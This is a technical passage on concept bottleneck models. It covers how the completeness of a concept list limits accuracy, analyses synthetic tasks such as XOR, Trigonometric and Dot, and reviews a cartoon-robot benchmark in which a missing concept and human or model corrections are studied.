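Without any concepts, the best guess is always "no", which is right 75% of the time. If c1 is false, the label is certainly "no". If c1 is true, the label is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty in half the cases, or 0.50 bits on average. Knowing c1 removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty. But guessing "no" is still at least as good as guessing "yes", whether c1 is true or false, so accuracy stays at 75%.

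On its own, c1 therefore provides 38% of the information about the label. Its completeness score is 0 if a_r is the accuracy of the best constant guess, and 0.5 if a_r is the accuracy of a coin toss.

In the example above, "yes" and "no" are equally good guesses when c1 is true. Peña and Nilsson give an example without such a tie. The label is always "yes" when a concept is absent and "yes" two-thirds of the time when it is present. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, it carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. The best guess is still "yes" either way, so accuracy is 83% whether or not the concept is known. If the input reveals this concept and nothing else of use, an empty concept list supports the same accuracy as the input, even though I(Y;X|C) is 0.19 bits.

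Mutual information constrains accuracy, and Guyon and Elisseeff mention this as a reason to select variables by it, but the constraint is loose. If half a bit of uncertainty remains about a yes-or-no label, the best accuracy can be anywhere from 75% to 89%. The concept c1 allows 75%, while a concept that matches the label 89% of the time, both when the concept is true and when it is false, allows 89%.

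Information about the label matters apart from accuracy when people need probabilities as well as labels. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The lowest possible average cross-entropy is the conditional entropy of the label given whatever the predictor receives, a fact Espinosa Zarlenga uses in a derivation. For a predictor that receives only true concepts, this minimum is H(Y|C). In the AND task, learning c1 lets a model reduce its loss from 0.81 to 0.50 bits without changing any of its answers. Peña and Nilsson recommend the smallest feature set that keeps the best accuracy if only the label matters, and the smallest set that keeps the label's probabilities if confidence matters too.

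### How many classes a concept list can separate

For hard concepts, simple counting gives a limit on accuracy. A list of k yes-or-no concepts has at most 2^k combinations of values, and the label predictor can assign only one label to each. It can therefore name at most 2^k classes and gets every example of the others wrong. With K equally frequent classes,

A*(C) ≤ 2^k / K.

Seven binary concepts have 128 combinations, so they cap accuracy at 64% on a task with 200 equally frequent classes. Eight concepts have 256 combinations, enough to remove the cap. The same formula gives the 25% figure for the CelebA task, where six concepts had to separate 256 classes.

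Seven concepts score much higher when measured by the information they supply than by the accuracy they allow. Suppose that 56 of the 128 combinations belong to one species each, and that pairs of species share the other 72. Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.64 bits, and the concepts supply 6.92 of them, or 91%. But for 144 of the species, the rule chooses between two equally likely candidates, so accuracy is 64%.

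The bound can prove that a list of concepts is too short, but not that it is long enough. Lists meet it easily because the formula allows far more combinations than real concepts produce. CUB's 15 options for belly colour could form 32,768 combinations, but a bird with a single belly colour can have only 15 of them. The 40 object parts of PartImageNet allow about a trillion combinations for 158 classes, yet a classifier given the true parts reached only about 12% accuracy.

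In principle, a single soft concept, a number between 0 and 1, can encode any number of classes if the label predictor can distinguish small enough differences. *VLG-CBM* (2024) gives a more practical result about using k "concepts" to imitate a linear classifier on a network layer with d activations. When the concepts are random weighted sums of those activations, the paper's upper limit on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it reaches zero when k = d. Enough soft concepts can therefore reproduce the classifier even if the concepts mean nothing.

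Even when the counting bound does not limit accuracy, the extra information in soft values affects it. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* reports that rounding the concept predictions to 0 or 1 substantially reduced an ordinary CBM's accuracy on CUB.

### The cost of removing one concept

In the earlier examples, removing one of two identical concepts lost no information about the label, but removing the other as well loses whatever information they provided. Removing one parity bit lost all the information about the label, so removing another loses nothing more. The information lost by removing a concept c, in bits, is I(Y;c|the remaining concepts), so it can differ for the same concept depending on which other concepts are on the list.

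Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, use this quantity to decide whether a concept is worth adding. They compare the label's probabilities with and without the new concept, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The average divergence over the data is the information that the concept adds to the existing list. For recognising a Tesla Model X, tinted glass is not worth adding because it is irrelevant, and a concept that repeats what is already on the list is not worth adding because it is redundant. The corresponding property, which they call expressiveness, requires that a model using the new concept have a lower expected loss than one without it, given enough training data. Expressiveness therefore also depends on the model, since a linear label predictor may be unable to use information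 that a concept contains.

Near-duplicates are harder to judge than exact copies. Guyon and Elisseeff describe two measurements that each average −1 in one class and +1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Either measurement alone separates the classes with 84% accuracy. Using both gives 92%, because averaging reduces the noise. The two measurements look redundant and correlate strongly across the dataset, but removing one lowers accuracy by eight points. Combining noisy annotations of related properties, such as the colours of a bird's wing and back, could improve accuracy in the same way.

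In the AND task, c1 is worth 0.31 bits on its own and 0.50 bits to someone who already knows c2. It is tempting to ask how much of the total of 0.81 bits is joint, meaning that only the two concepts together provide it. Published answers differ:

- *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) puts the joint part at 0.19 bits. It counts 0.31 bits as unique to each concept, on the grounds that independent concepts cannot carry the same information.
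- *Multivariate information measures* (2011) reports 0.50 bits under a method called partial information decomposition, which treats the other 0.31 bits as information that both concepts provide.
- *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) arrives at 0.31 bits, the most that a signal can convey about the label without revealing anything about either concept individually.

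The loss from removing a concept is the same no matter who is right. When c2 is already on the list, removing c1 reduces information about the label by 0.50 bits and accuracy by 25 percentage points.

### Why a removal curve needs a stated order

*Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) combines duplication and joint dependence in one example with five yes-or-no concepts, c1 to c5. The label is "yes" if exactly one of c1 and c2 is true. The concept c4 is always the opposite of c2, so either can replace the other, and c5 is always the opposite of c3. The eight possible combinations of values are equally likely.

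John and colleagues call c1 strongly relevant because it adds information even when all the other concepts are known. They call c2 and c4 weakly relevant because each adds nothing when all the other concepts are known but becomes essential if the other is removed. The remaining two are irrelevant. Testing one concept at a time would lead to rejecting all five, since none of them alone changes the probability of the label.

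The best possible accuracy depends on the order in which someone removes the concepts:

| Order of removal | 5 left | 4 left | 3 left | 2 left | 1 left | 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3, c5, c4, c2, c1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| c2, c4, c3, c5, c1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| c1, then the rest in any order | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With two concepts left, accuracy can be perfect or no better than guessing, depending on which two remain. There is therefore no single curve of accuracy against the number of concepts, and a published curve means little without the rule used to choose which concepts to remove. An average over many random removal orders is well defined, but it measures something different from accuracy when the least useful concepts are removed first.

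Another option is to plot the best accuracy that any list of each size supports. This curve is unique, but finding it can be impractical. *The Best Two Independent Measurements Are Not the Two Best* (Cover, 1974) showed that the concepts that do best individually may not form the best list, even if they are independent within each class. *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem* (Cover and Van Campenhout, 1977) proved that subsets of measurements can have any order of error rates, provided that adding a measurement never increases the error. Peña and Nilsson extended this result to discrete features with any fixed number of values, which includes yes-or-no concepts. No shortcut can therefore guarantee the best list of a given size. To find the best ten of CUB's 112 concepts, an exhaustive search would have to compare about 57 trillion lists.

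These are worst-case results, and results on real data may be much better. Peña and Nilsson also prove that if every combination of concept values is possible and no combination has a tie for the most likely label, any concept that can be removed from the full list without losing accuracy can still be removed without loss after other such concepts are gone. These concepts can therefore be removed in any order, and exactly one smallest list keeps the full accuracy. The order matters again when removing more concepts from that list.

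Concept datasets often violate the first condition. Exact copies of a concept always have the same value, and CUB's species profiles use only 200 of the 2^112 possible combinations of values. A constructed task in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) has 15 possible yes-or-no concepts and requires at least three, and seven different combinations of concepts allow accurate classification. Losing a concept may then leave accuracy unchanged, as long as one of the other combinations is still available.

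*AnyBottle* learns an order for its concepts instead of searching for the best one. It uses nested dropout, which repeatedly cuts off the end of the concept list during training and so pushes the most useful concepts towards the front. On three of its image datasets, 27 or fewer concepts are enough for 90% of the accuracy that the same model reaches with its full list. ISIC-7, a set of skin images, needs 135 concepts for 90% and more than twice as many for 98%. The early concepts account for most of the accuracy partly because training put them first, so accuracy could fall much more steeply if concepts were removed at random.

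### When a shorter list improves accuracy

A*(C) cannot rise when a concept is removed, but the accuracy of a trained model can. John and colleagues built a dataset whose label depends on four features, then added one feature of pure noise and another that agrees with the label 75% of the time. The second one caused a decision-tree program to build a poor tree. Removing features step by step from the full list reduced the error from 18.8% to zero. On a five-bit parity task with five irrelevant features, the same method reduced the error from 50% to zero. Starting from an empty list would have been difficult there, because the first four correct additions bring no improvement.

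Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyse this trade-off for CBMs whose concepts are directions in the output of a pretrained image encoder. They express a CBM's expected error as the sum of two terms. The first is a fraction of the error of a linear model that uses the whole output, and this fraction is smaller when the CBM has fewer concepts. The second is proportional to ε, the squared size of the part of the true linear rule that the concepts cannot express, and it grows with the amount of training data. Using fewer concepts therefore helps when training data is scarce, but missing concepts matter more as the amount of data grows.

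The exact formula is doubtful. Its proof replaces the pseudoinverse of a matrix product with the product of the separate pseudoinverses, which is not valid in general. If the label is an exact multiple of a single concept's value, one training example is enough to find the multiplier, so the error should be zero. The formula instead gives almost the same error as for the model without concepts.

The experiments still support the general pattern. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared lists of 20, 30 and 50 soft concepts and trained on 40 to 10,000 images. The shorter lists did better with fewer than about 100 images and the longer ones with more than about 200. Removing concepts can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy depending on the size of the training set, even when the concepts are removed in the same order.

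## Small tasks with labels computed from known factors

Researchers can rarely compute A\*(C), the best accuracy achievable from the concepts, for photographs. In a constructed task, a formula generates the input, the concepts and the label, so researchers can compute A\*(C) from the formula. *Concept Embedding Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the CelebA task with 256 classes, has three such tasks, called XOR, Trigonometric and Dot. In these tasks, researchers can compare the exact completeness of the concepts with the accuracy gap.

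### The models and their results

For each of the three tasks, the researchers generated 3,000 samples and kept 600 for testing. The concept encoder was a small network with two hidden layers, and the label predictor was linear. They trained the CBMs jointly, with λ = 1, and averaged the results over five runs. The soft CBM passed probabilities, not raw scores, to the label predictor.

They also tested their own design, the concept embedding model, which passes on a vector for each concept instead of a single number. The network computes two vectors per concept from the input, e⁺ for "true" and e⁻ for "false", and uses both to compute the probability p that the concept is true. The label predictor receives the mixture p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻. In the blackbird example, a person who corrects "yellow crown" from 0.1 to 1 replaces a vector that is mostly e⁻ with e⁺. The researchers replaced p with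 the true value a quarter of the time during training to make such corrections more effective.

The concept annotations constrain only p. Two birds with yellow crowns can have different e⁺ vectors, so the vectors can contain any information from the image that helps predict the label.

The unconstrained network's narrow layer has as many units as the embedding model's. On the XOR task, that is 256, compared with two in the CBMs. This difference matters less than it seems because, without a concept loss, even a single unit could output the label itself.

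| Task | Best accuracy from true concepts | Unconstrained network | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
| Trigonometric | 75% | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 75% | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 97.1% |
| CelebA | at least 25% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

The first column comes from the derivations below, and the other columns are the published results. All the concept-based models predicted the concepts about equally well, so concept accuracy does not explain the differences between them.

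### XOR: a complete set and a linear label predictor

The input is two random numbers between 0 and 1. Each concept is true if its number is above 0.5, and the label is "yes" if exactly one concept is true. This is the two-bit parity task again, so the concepts are complete. Yet both CBMs do little better than chance.

The label predictor is the cause. It computes the score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and turns it into a probability of "yes", which is above 50% when the score is positive.

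| c₁, c₂ | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | b |
| 1, 0 | yes | b + w₁ |
| 0, 1 | yes | b + w₂ |
| 1, 1 | no | b + w₁ + w₂ |

The two "yes" scores add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the two "no" scores, so the average score is the same for both labels whatever the weights. Training minimises the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes), which penalises a confident mistake more than it rewards an equally confident correct answer. The loss is therefore lowest when w₁, w₂ and b are all zero. Every input then gets a probability of 50%, and the loss is 1 bit, the same as with no concepts.

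A linear rule can be more accurate than this. With w₁ = w₂ = 2 and b = −1, the four scores are −1, 1, 1 and 3, and only the last has the wrong sign, so the rule is right 75% of the time. But that wrong score, which occurs when both concepts are true, is also the largest. It raises the average loss to 1.44 bits, so training moves away from this rule. The hard CBM's accuracy of 51.3% is 48.7 points below the 100% that the concepts allow. The linear form of the predictor accounts for 25 of those points, and the loss function accounts for the rest.

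In a real training set, the four combinations are not exactly equally common, so the weights end up slightly off zero and which answer the model gives depends on chance. The hard CBM classified 308 of the 600 test points correctly (51.33%), with no measurable variation between runs. One would expect this result if the model gave nearly every input the same answer.

Passing on probabilities did not help. On a square with c₁ and c₂ as its axes, the two "yes" combinations are at opposite corners, as are the two "no" combinations. No straight line can separate the pairs, because the diagonals that connect them cross, and they still cross if each corner moves a little. The encoder could make the labels separable only by distorting the probabilities a great deal, for instance by giving both concepts a probability of only 0.4 whenever both are true. The concept loss discourages this because both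 concept predictions would be wrong.

A label predictor with one hidden layer could solve the task exactly. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, instead used a label predictor that builds a logical rule for each input and applies it to the concepts' truth values. On XOR it found all four correct rules, such as "yes if the first concept is false and the second is true". The rules use only the two concepts, but the network that builds them works from embedding vectors, so the model is not a pure bottleneck.

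### Trigonometric: signs without sizes

This task starts from three independent random numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The network receives seven values computed from them: h + sin h and h + cos h for each number, and the sum of the three squares. Each of the three concepts is whether one of the numbers is positive. The label is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is positive.

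The function h + sin h always increases with h, so the input determines all three hidden numbers and the best possible accuracy from the input is 100%. The paper incorrectly describes the transformation from the hidden numbers to the inputs as non-invertible.

The best accuracy from the concepts is lower because they give the signs of h₁ and h₂ but not their sizes. Half of the time the signs agree, and the label is certain. Otherwise the larger number decides, and it is equally likely to be the positive or the negative one. So

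A\*(C) = ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

The third concept does not affect the label. The researchers adapted the task from an earlier one and changed the label so that yes-or-no concepts could not determine it. A linear predictor loses no further accuracy, since it only has to count how many of the first two concepts are true.

The hard CBM scored 77.8%, which is above the supposed maximum. With 600 test points, the accuracy of a rule that is right 75% of the time has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so a moderately lucky test set could explain the excess. The published interval of 77.5% to 78.0% is much narrower, but it reflects differences between training runs, not the choice of test points. The encoder's mistakes may also have helped. For example, if h₁ is −0.1 and h₂ is 3, wrongly reporting the first concept as true turns a tie into a correct "yes".

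The soft CBM reached 98.4%, almost the same as the unconstrained network, because of leakage. Suppose the encoder outputs a probability for each concept that rises smoothly with h, such as p = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). For h₁ = 2 and h₂ = −0.5, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.38. With this formula, p₁ + p₂ exceeds 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ is positive, so a linear predictor can get every label right. The concept predictions are all correct too, since p is above 0.5 exactly when h is positive. Neither concept accuracy nor label accuracy would reveal that the concept list is incomplete.

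Barbiero and colleagues used the same task and listed four of their model's mistakes on it, which they attributed to wrongly predicted concepts. In all four, the first concept is false and the second is true. These values don't determine the label, so a rule based on the concepts would sometimes fail even if every concept were predicted correctly.

A more recent variant can be used to check this kind of calculation against an experiment. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses similar inputs and the same kind of concepts, but the label is "yes" if at least two of the three numbers are positive. The three concepts are then complete, and a classifier trained on their true values reached 100% accuracy. The paper then removes the third concept. If the first two agree, they determine the label. If they disagree, the label depends on the third, which is equally likely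 to be true or false. The numbers in this version have a correlation of 0.25, so two of them have the same sign 58% of the time. The best possible accuracy is therefore 58% plus half of the remaining 42%, or 79%. The trained classifier reached 78.6%.

The same paper has an eight-class image task based on simple shapes, with two of five concepts missing. The remaining concepts determine the class for two of the three shapes but leave four equally likely classes for the third. The best possible accuracy is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%, and the measured accuracy was 74.9%.

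### Dot: missing information in XOR form

The Dot task uses two random vectors in the plane, v₁ and v₂, and the label is "yes" if the angle between them is less than 90°. The network receives their sum and difference. It can recover both vectors from these, so the input again determines the label.

The concepts describe the vectors only roughly. The line through the origin at right angles to the direction (1, 1) divides the plane in half. The first concept is true if v₁ lies in the half that contains (1, 1), and the second is true if v₂ lies in the other half. If exactly one concept is true, both vectors lie in the same half.

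The best possible accuracy can be calculated from the angles, because all directions are equally likely. If two vectors are in the same half, each one's angle from the middle of that half is between −90° and 90°. All pairs of such angles form a square, and the pairs that differ by more than 90° fill two triangles in opposite corners, each with an eighth of the area. The label is therefore "yes" 75% of the time. If the vectors are in different halves, reversing one of them puts both in the same half and also reverses the label, so the label is "yes" only 25% of the time. The best rule is to guess "yes" if exactly one concept is true, and it is right 75% of the time.

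This is the same maximum as in the Trigonometric task, although the concepts supply much less information (0.19 bits out of 1, compared with 0.5). The Trigonometric concepts determine the label in half of the cases and give no information about it in the others, while the Dot concepts always leave some uncertainty.

The best rule for Dot is XOR. Neither concept is useful alone, and the argument about the scores applies again, so the logistic loss is lowest when all the weights are zero. Both CBMs scored about 48%, which is within chance variation of 50%. The best linear rule would be right 62.5% of the time, since it can give the best guess for three of the four combinations but must give the opposite guess for the fourth.

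The embedding model scored 97.1%. No rule that uses only the two true concept values can exceed 75%, except by luck with the test points, so about 22 points of this accuracy must come from other information in the model's vectors. The researchers designed Dot to show this advantage of embeddings over soft concepts, and Trigonometric to show the advantage of soft concepts over hard ones. The results show that such cases are possible but not how common they are.

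### Telling a short list from a simple predictor

*Concept Embedding Models* attributes the low accuracy of CBMs on XOR and Trigonometric to labels that are not a linear function of the concepts, and on Dot and CelebA to incomplete concepts. The derivations suggest a different grouping. The only problem in XOR is the linear predictor, the only problem in Trigonometric is missing information, and Dot has both problems.

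| Task | Best rule of any kind | Best linear rule | Hard CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 100% | 75% | 51.3% |
| Trigonometric | 75% | 75% | 77.8% |
| Dot | 75% | 62.5% | 48.0% |

From the last column alone, a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that XOR and Dot have equally poor concept lists. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* notes that an incomplete list and an overly simple predictor both lower accuracy and raise leakage. In its image task with simple shapes, a linear predictor with all five true concepts reached 80.7% accuracy after the researchers made the label less linear, not far from the 74.9% with two concepts missing.

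The paper recommends training several predictors on the true concepts, starting with a linear one and moving to more complex ones. If even the complex predictors are inaccurate, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. On XOR, accuracy would rise from about 50% to 100%, and on Dot it would stop at 75%. The procedure works well with two or three concepts, where every combination occurs hundreds of times in the training data. With 112 concepts, a complex predictor can also be inaccurate because it has too few examples.

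### CelebA: a weak network to compare with

The CelebA task uses real photographs, but its labels also come from a formula. Eight attributes define the class, and the models receive annotations for only six of them. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) lists the eight most balanced attributes as smiling, male, heavy makeup, mouth open, attractive, wearing lipstick, high cheekbones and wavy hair. The two attributes without annotations are the least balanced of the eight, most likely heavy makeup and wavy hair, based on the order in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018).

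The 25% calculated earlier for the six true concepts assumed the worst case, in which the hidden attributes are independent coin flips, so A\*(C) is at least 25%. It is probably well above that, because the hidden attributes are not evenly split and the named ones help predict them. For example, someone with heavy makeup is likely to be wearing lipstick. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives a formula for the best accuracy from known concepts in a simpler setting, with normally distributed variables and a linear rule for the label. In that formula, the known concepts can recover part of the hidden signal through correlations, and only the rest is lost.

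With a quarter of the defining attributes missing, the hard CBM scored 24.2% and the unconstrained network 26.8%, a gap of only 2.6 points. The embedding model beat the unconstrained network by 3.8 points.

The gap is small because the unconstrained network performs badly. The researchers used about 16,900 photographs, one in twelve of the training set, and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels. After setting some aside for validation and testing, they had an average of about 46 training images per class, though many classes had far fewer. A single wrong attribute also makes the whole answer wrong. If a network judged each of the eight attributes correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all eight right only 27% of the time. The unconstrained network receives no attribute labels, so nothing in its training shows that two classes differ only in, for example, whether the person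 is smiling. This may be why adding concept annotations improved accuracy.

Later results confirm that models can score above 26.8% using the photographs. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) repeated the task with the same type of image network. Its CBMs scored about 24% and the embedding model scored 31.0%. A new version of the embedding model, trained with a more elaborate scheme of simulated corrections, reached 38.1%, which is 14 points higher than the hard CBM of 2022.

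Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues still used the task as one of their benchmarks in 2025. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, based their own CelebA task on it and used a much stronger pretrained image encoder, CLIP. A linear probe on CLIP scored 39.1%, the same as a joint CBM, while a sequential CBM scored 35.5%. Another CBM they tested reached 42.4%, so the linear probe is still a weak reference, and the zero gap between it and the joint CBM is not evidence that the concepts are complete.

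### Completeness and gap side by side

The completeness scores below use A\*(C) as the accuracy from the concepts. Chance is 50% for the first three tasks and 0.4% for CelebA. The expected gap in the table is the network's accuracy minus A\*(C), which is the gap the CBM would have if it made full use of the concepts and nothing else.

| Task | Completeness score | Expected gap | Gap of the hard CBM | Gap of the soft CBM |
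|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1.01 | −0.7 points | 48.0 points | 47.9 points |
| Trigonometric | 0.52 | 23.5 points | 20.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Dot | 0.53 | 22.6 points | 49.6 points | 49.4 points |
| CelebA | at least 0.93 | at most 1.8 points | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |

XOR has a complete concept set and a gap of 48 points. The Trigonometric set is about half complete, yet the soft CBM has a negligible gap. Dot has almost the same completeness score as Trigonometric, but its soft CBM has a gap of 49 points.

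On CelebA, the score and the gap agree only because both depend on the same weak network. If a better network could identify every class, the score for the same six concepts could be as low as 0.25.

Some of these failures disappear if the score uses the same kind of label predictor as the CBM. With a linear predictor trained on the logistic loss, the scores for XOR and Dot fall to about zero, and the expected gaps become 49 and 48 points, close to the actual ones. But the Trigonometric score doesn't change, because no predictor does better than a linear one on that task's true concepts. The expected gap there is still 23.5 points, while the soft CBM's actual gap is 0.1 points.

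## A benchmark in which the missing concept is known

Skirzyński and colleagues built a benchmark of images whose labels follow a rule they wrote, so they know which concept is missing from a list and which images that affects. They also corrected the models' mistakes in detecting concepts at test time, which separates the accuracy lost to those mistakes from the accuracy lost to the missing concept.

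### Glorps and Drents

The images are 32 by 32 pixels and show cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts vary, and each comes in two kinds, such as a round or a square head. The feet are either pointy or flat, and each kind has five shapes.

A program gives every robot a score:

score = 6 × n + 8 × (pointy feet) − 3 × (knees) − 2 × (elbows) − 16.5.

Here n is how many of five features the robot has: a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears. The robot is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2 × score)). A robot with three of these features, knees and no elbows scores −1.5 if its feet are flat, which makes it almost certainly a Drent, and 6.5 if they are pointy, which makes it almost certainly a Glorp. Only 8% of robots score so close to zero that the label is in real doubt, so someone who knew every feature would predict the label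 correctly 99% of the time. A linear label predictor can represent this rule, so the problem that made the CBMs fail on XOR does not arise.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared two hand-made concept lists. The "oracle" list has seven concepts from the rule, including a single concept for whether the feet are pointy or flat. It serves as the complete list, although it omits elbows, which also affect the label. The best possible accuracy from the true values of these seven concepts is 93.0%, calculated by going through every combination of features.

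The "discovered" list simulates the concepts people would write down after looking at a limited sample. The 3,800 training robots have only six of the ten foot shapes, so the list has one concept for each of those six, such as "flat square feet", and none for pointy or flat feet in general. With the other six properties, the list has 12 concepts. The 10,000 test robots have all ten shapes equally often, so all six foot concepts are false for 40% of them.

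On robots like those in the training sample, the discovered list is as complete as the oracle list and would get the same completeness score, because each of the six shapes is either pointy or flat. The discovered list becomes incomplete only when robots with new feet appear.

### What correction repairs

The CBM in these experiments uses independent training, hard concepts and a logistic regression as its label predictor. Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot's concepts only if the answers were reasonably likely to change the prediction. The unconstrained network scored 88%. All results are averages over ten training runs.

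With the oracle list, the CBM scored 84.5% before any correction, about 3.5 points below the unconstrained network, and 92.0% after full correction, about 4 points above it. Both scores use the same list, so the initial shortfall came from concepts the encoder predicted incorrectly.

Nearly all of the CBM's errors came from one concept, knees, which are so small at this resolution that the encoder detects them no better than chance. Under the labelling rule, the knees decide the CBM's answer for about 31% of robots. If the model gets the other concepts right and guesses the knees at random, its accuracy is 50% on those robots and 84.4% overall, close to the measured 84.5%. A model that ignored knees could reach 91.3%, so the CBM would have done better without the concept until someone could supply its true value.

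An experiment with the label predictor's weights confirms this. Skirzyński and colleagues required the weight on knees to be zero or positive, as a practitioner who misjudged the concept might. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero. This made the CBM more accurate before correction, so someone who looked only at uncorrected accuracy would have approved the change. But full correction added only 1 to 2 points, instead of about 8.

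The benefit also depends on who makes the corrections. The researchers compared a simulated expert, who was right about each concept 80% of the time, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model from 2025 that was also right about 80% of the time on average. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections did, while the language model's produced only 11% because its answers about knees were no better than chance. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the results swapped too.

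### What correction cannot supply

With the discovered list, the CBM went from 77.6% to 85.7% after full correction, still about two points below the unconstrained network. The remaining errors are mostly on robots with new feet:

| Test robots | Best possible, oracle list | Corrected CBM, oracle list | Best possible, discovered list | Corrected CBM, discovered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot shape seen in training | 93.0% | 93% | 93.0% | 92% |
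| New foot shape | 93.0% | 91% | 77.4% | 77% |
| All | 93.0% | 92.0% | 86.8% | 85.7% |

The best possible accuracies follow from the labelling rule, and the CBM came within about two points of them everywhere.

Suppose one copy of the robot with three features and knees has flat L-shaped feet and another has pointy three-sided feet, and neither foot shape appears in the training sample. One robot is a Drent and the other a Glorp, but their 12 concept values are identical and all correct. A person checking the list has nothing to change, and the label predictor must give both robots the same answer. For robots with new feet, the best possible rule is to answer "Glorp" if at least three of the five features are present, which is right 77.4% of the time.

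Full correction removed about 8 of the roughly 10 points by which this CBM trailed the network. The remaining 2 points, which the first section's method would attribute to missing concepts, understate the accuracy lost to them, because the corrections also gave the CBM the true values for knees, which the network could not detect well. A fairer comparison is between the two corrected CBMs. The one with the discovered list is 6.3 points less accurate, and the labelling rule implies a difference of 6.2.

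### Three richer models

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three designs that let information from the image reach the label by routes other than the values of the named concepts. The first is the concept embedding model described earlier. The second, the probabilistic CBM, represents each concept as a distribution over vectors to express uncertainty. The third, the energy-based CBM, learns to score how well an image, its concepts and a label fit together.

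| Model | Oracle list, uncorrected | Oracle list, fully corrected | Discovered list, uncorrected | Discovered list, up to 3 corrected | Discovered list, fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Embedding model | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 84.3% |

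With the discovered list, none of the architectures beat the unconstrained network's 88%, even with perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that no architecture can make up for a missing concept. That conclusion is too strong for the embedding model, which was eight points better than the CBM before correction and matched the unconstrained network after it. But the embedding model gained little from correction, and its weakness on new feet has a clear cause.

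The researchers trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the embeddings of the six foot concepts. When they trained and tested it on robots with new feet, it was right at least 99% of the time, so the embeddings contained the information. When they trained it on the training robots and then applied it to new feet, its accuracy in four runs was 90%, 58%, 48% and 30%. The embeddings represented new feet differently from familiar ones, and the label predictor had only learned to use the familiar form. In three of the four runs, the embedding model's own accuracy on robots with new feet was between 71% and 74%, lower than if it had ignored feet and counted the five features. In the other run, where the probe reached 90%, the model's accuracy was 83%.

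The probe could have reached 99% without the embeddings containing any general notion of pointiness. There are only four new foot shapes, and the probe saw all four in training, so it may have learned to recognise those four shapes, two of which are pointy.

The probabilistic CBM fails because its corrections replace a concept's image-based vector with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits those two vectors to the concept detector, so if the detector cannot recognise a concept, as with knees, they end up almost identical. The correction then removes information that came from the image and adds hardly any. The effect was clearest with a second labelling rule that depends on only three concepts and makes 87.5% of robots Glorps. With the oracle list, correcting up to three concepts left the probabilistic CBM at 87.2% accuracy, about what it would score by always answering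 "Glorp", while the ordinary CBM reached 96.6%.

In the energy-based CBM, learning the concepts harms the part of the model that predicts labels. The model uses a single encoding of each image to detect concepts and, before any correction, to predict the label. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it on the discovered list's data without the concept terms in the training loss, its accuracy rose by 8 points (about 6 on familiar feet and 11 on new ones). They attribute the harm to the concepts being incomplete. The concepts' level of detail could also be responsible, because the encoder must distinguish six foot shapes in tiny images for the discovered list, but only detect whether feet are pointy for the oracle list.

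The new feet never appeared in the training data, so the three models' label predictors could not learn what they meant. This is a harder problem than an ordinary gap in a concept list. When the unnamed property does vary in the training data, as in the Dot task, a richer model can learn to use it. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adding a side channel to an earlier design recovered the accuracy lost to incomplete concepts and kept corrections effective. In that model, correcting a concept also updates other concepts and the side channel if they are statistically related to it.

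Most side channels stay fixed when someone corrects a concept, so a correction can create a combination of concept and side-channel values that did not occur in training, and this can increase the model's loss. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, studied models with five named concepts and between 2 and 15 unnamed ones. Correcting named concepts increased the loss more often when the label depended more on the unnamed ones. On CUB, they trained models on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and again found that corrections did more harm when the list was less complete. Training the models to do well after full correction helped, but in 91% of the sampled correction orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point, usually by a small amount. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the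 loss reduced this to 51% with almost no effect on accuracy.

### Sudoku: a complete list with many concepts

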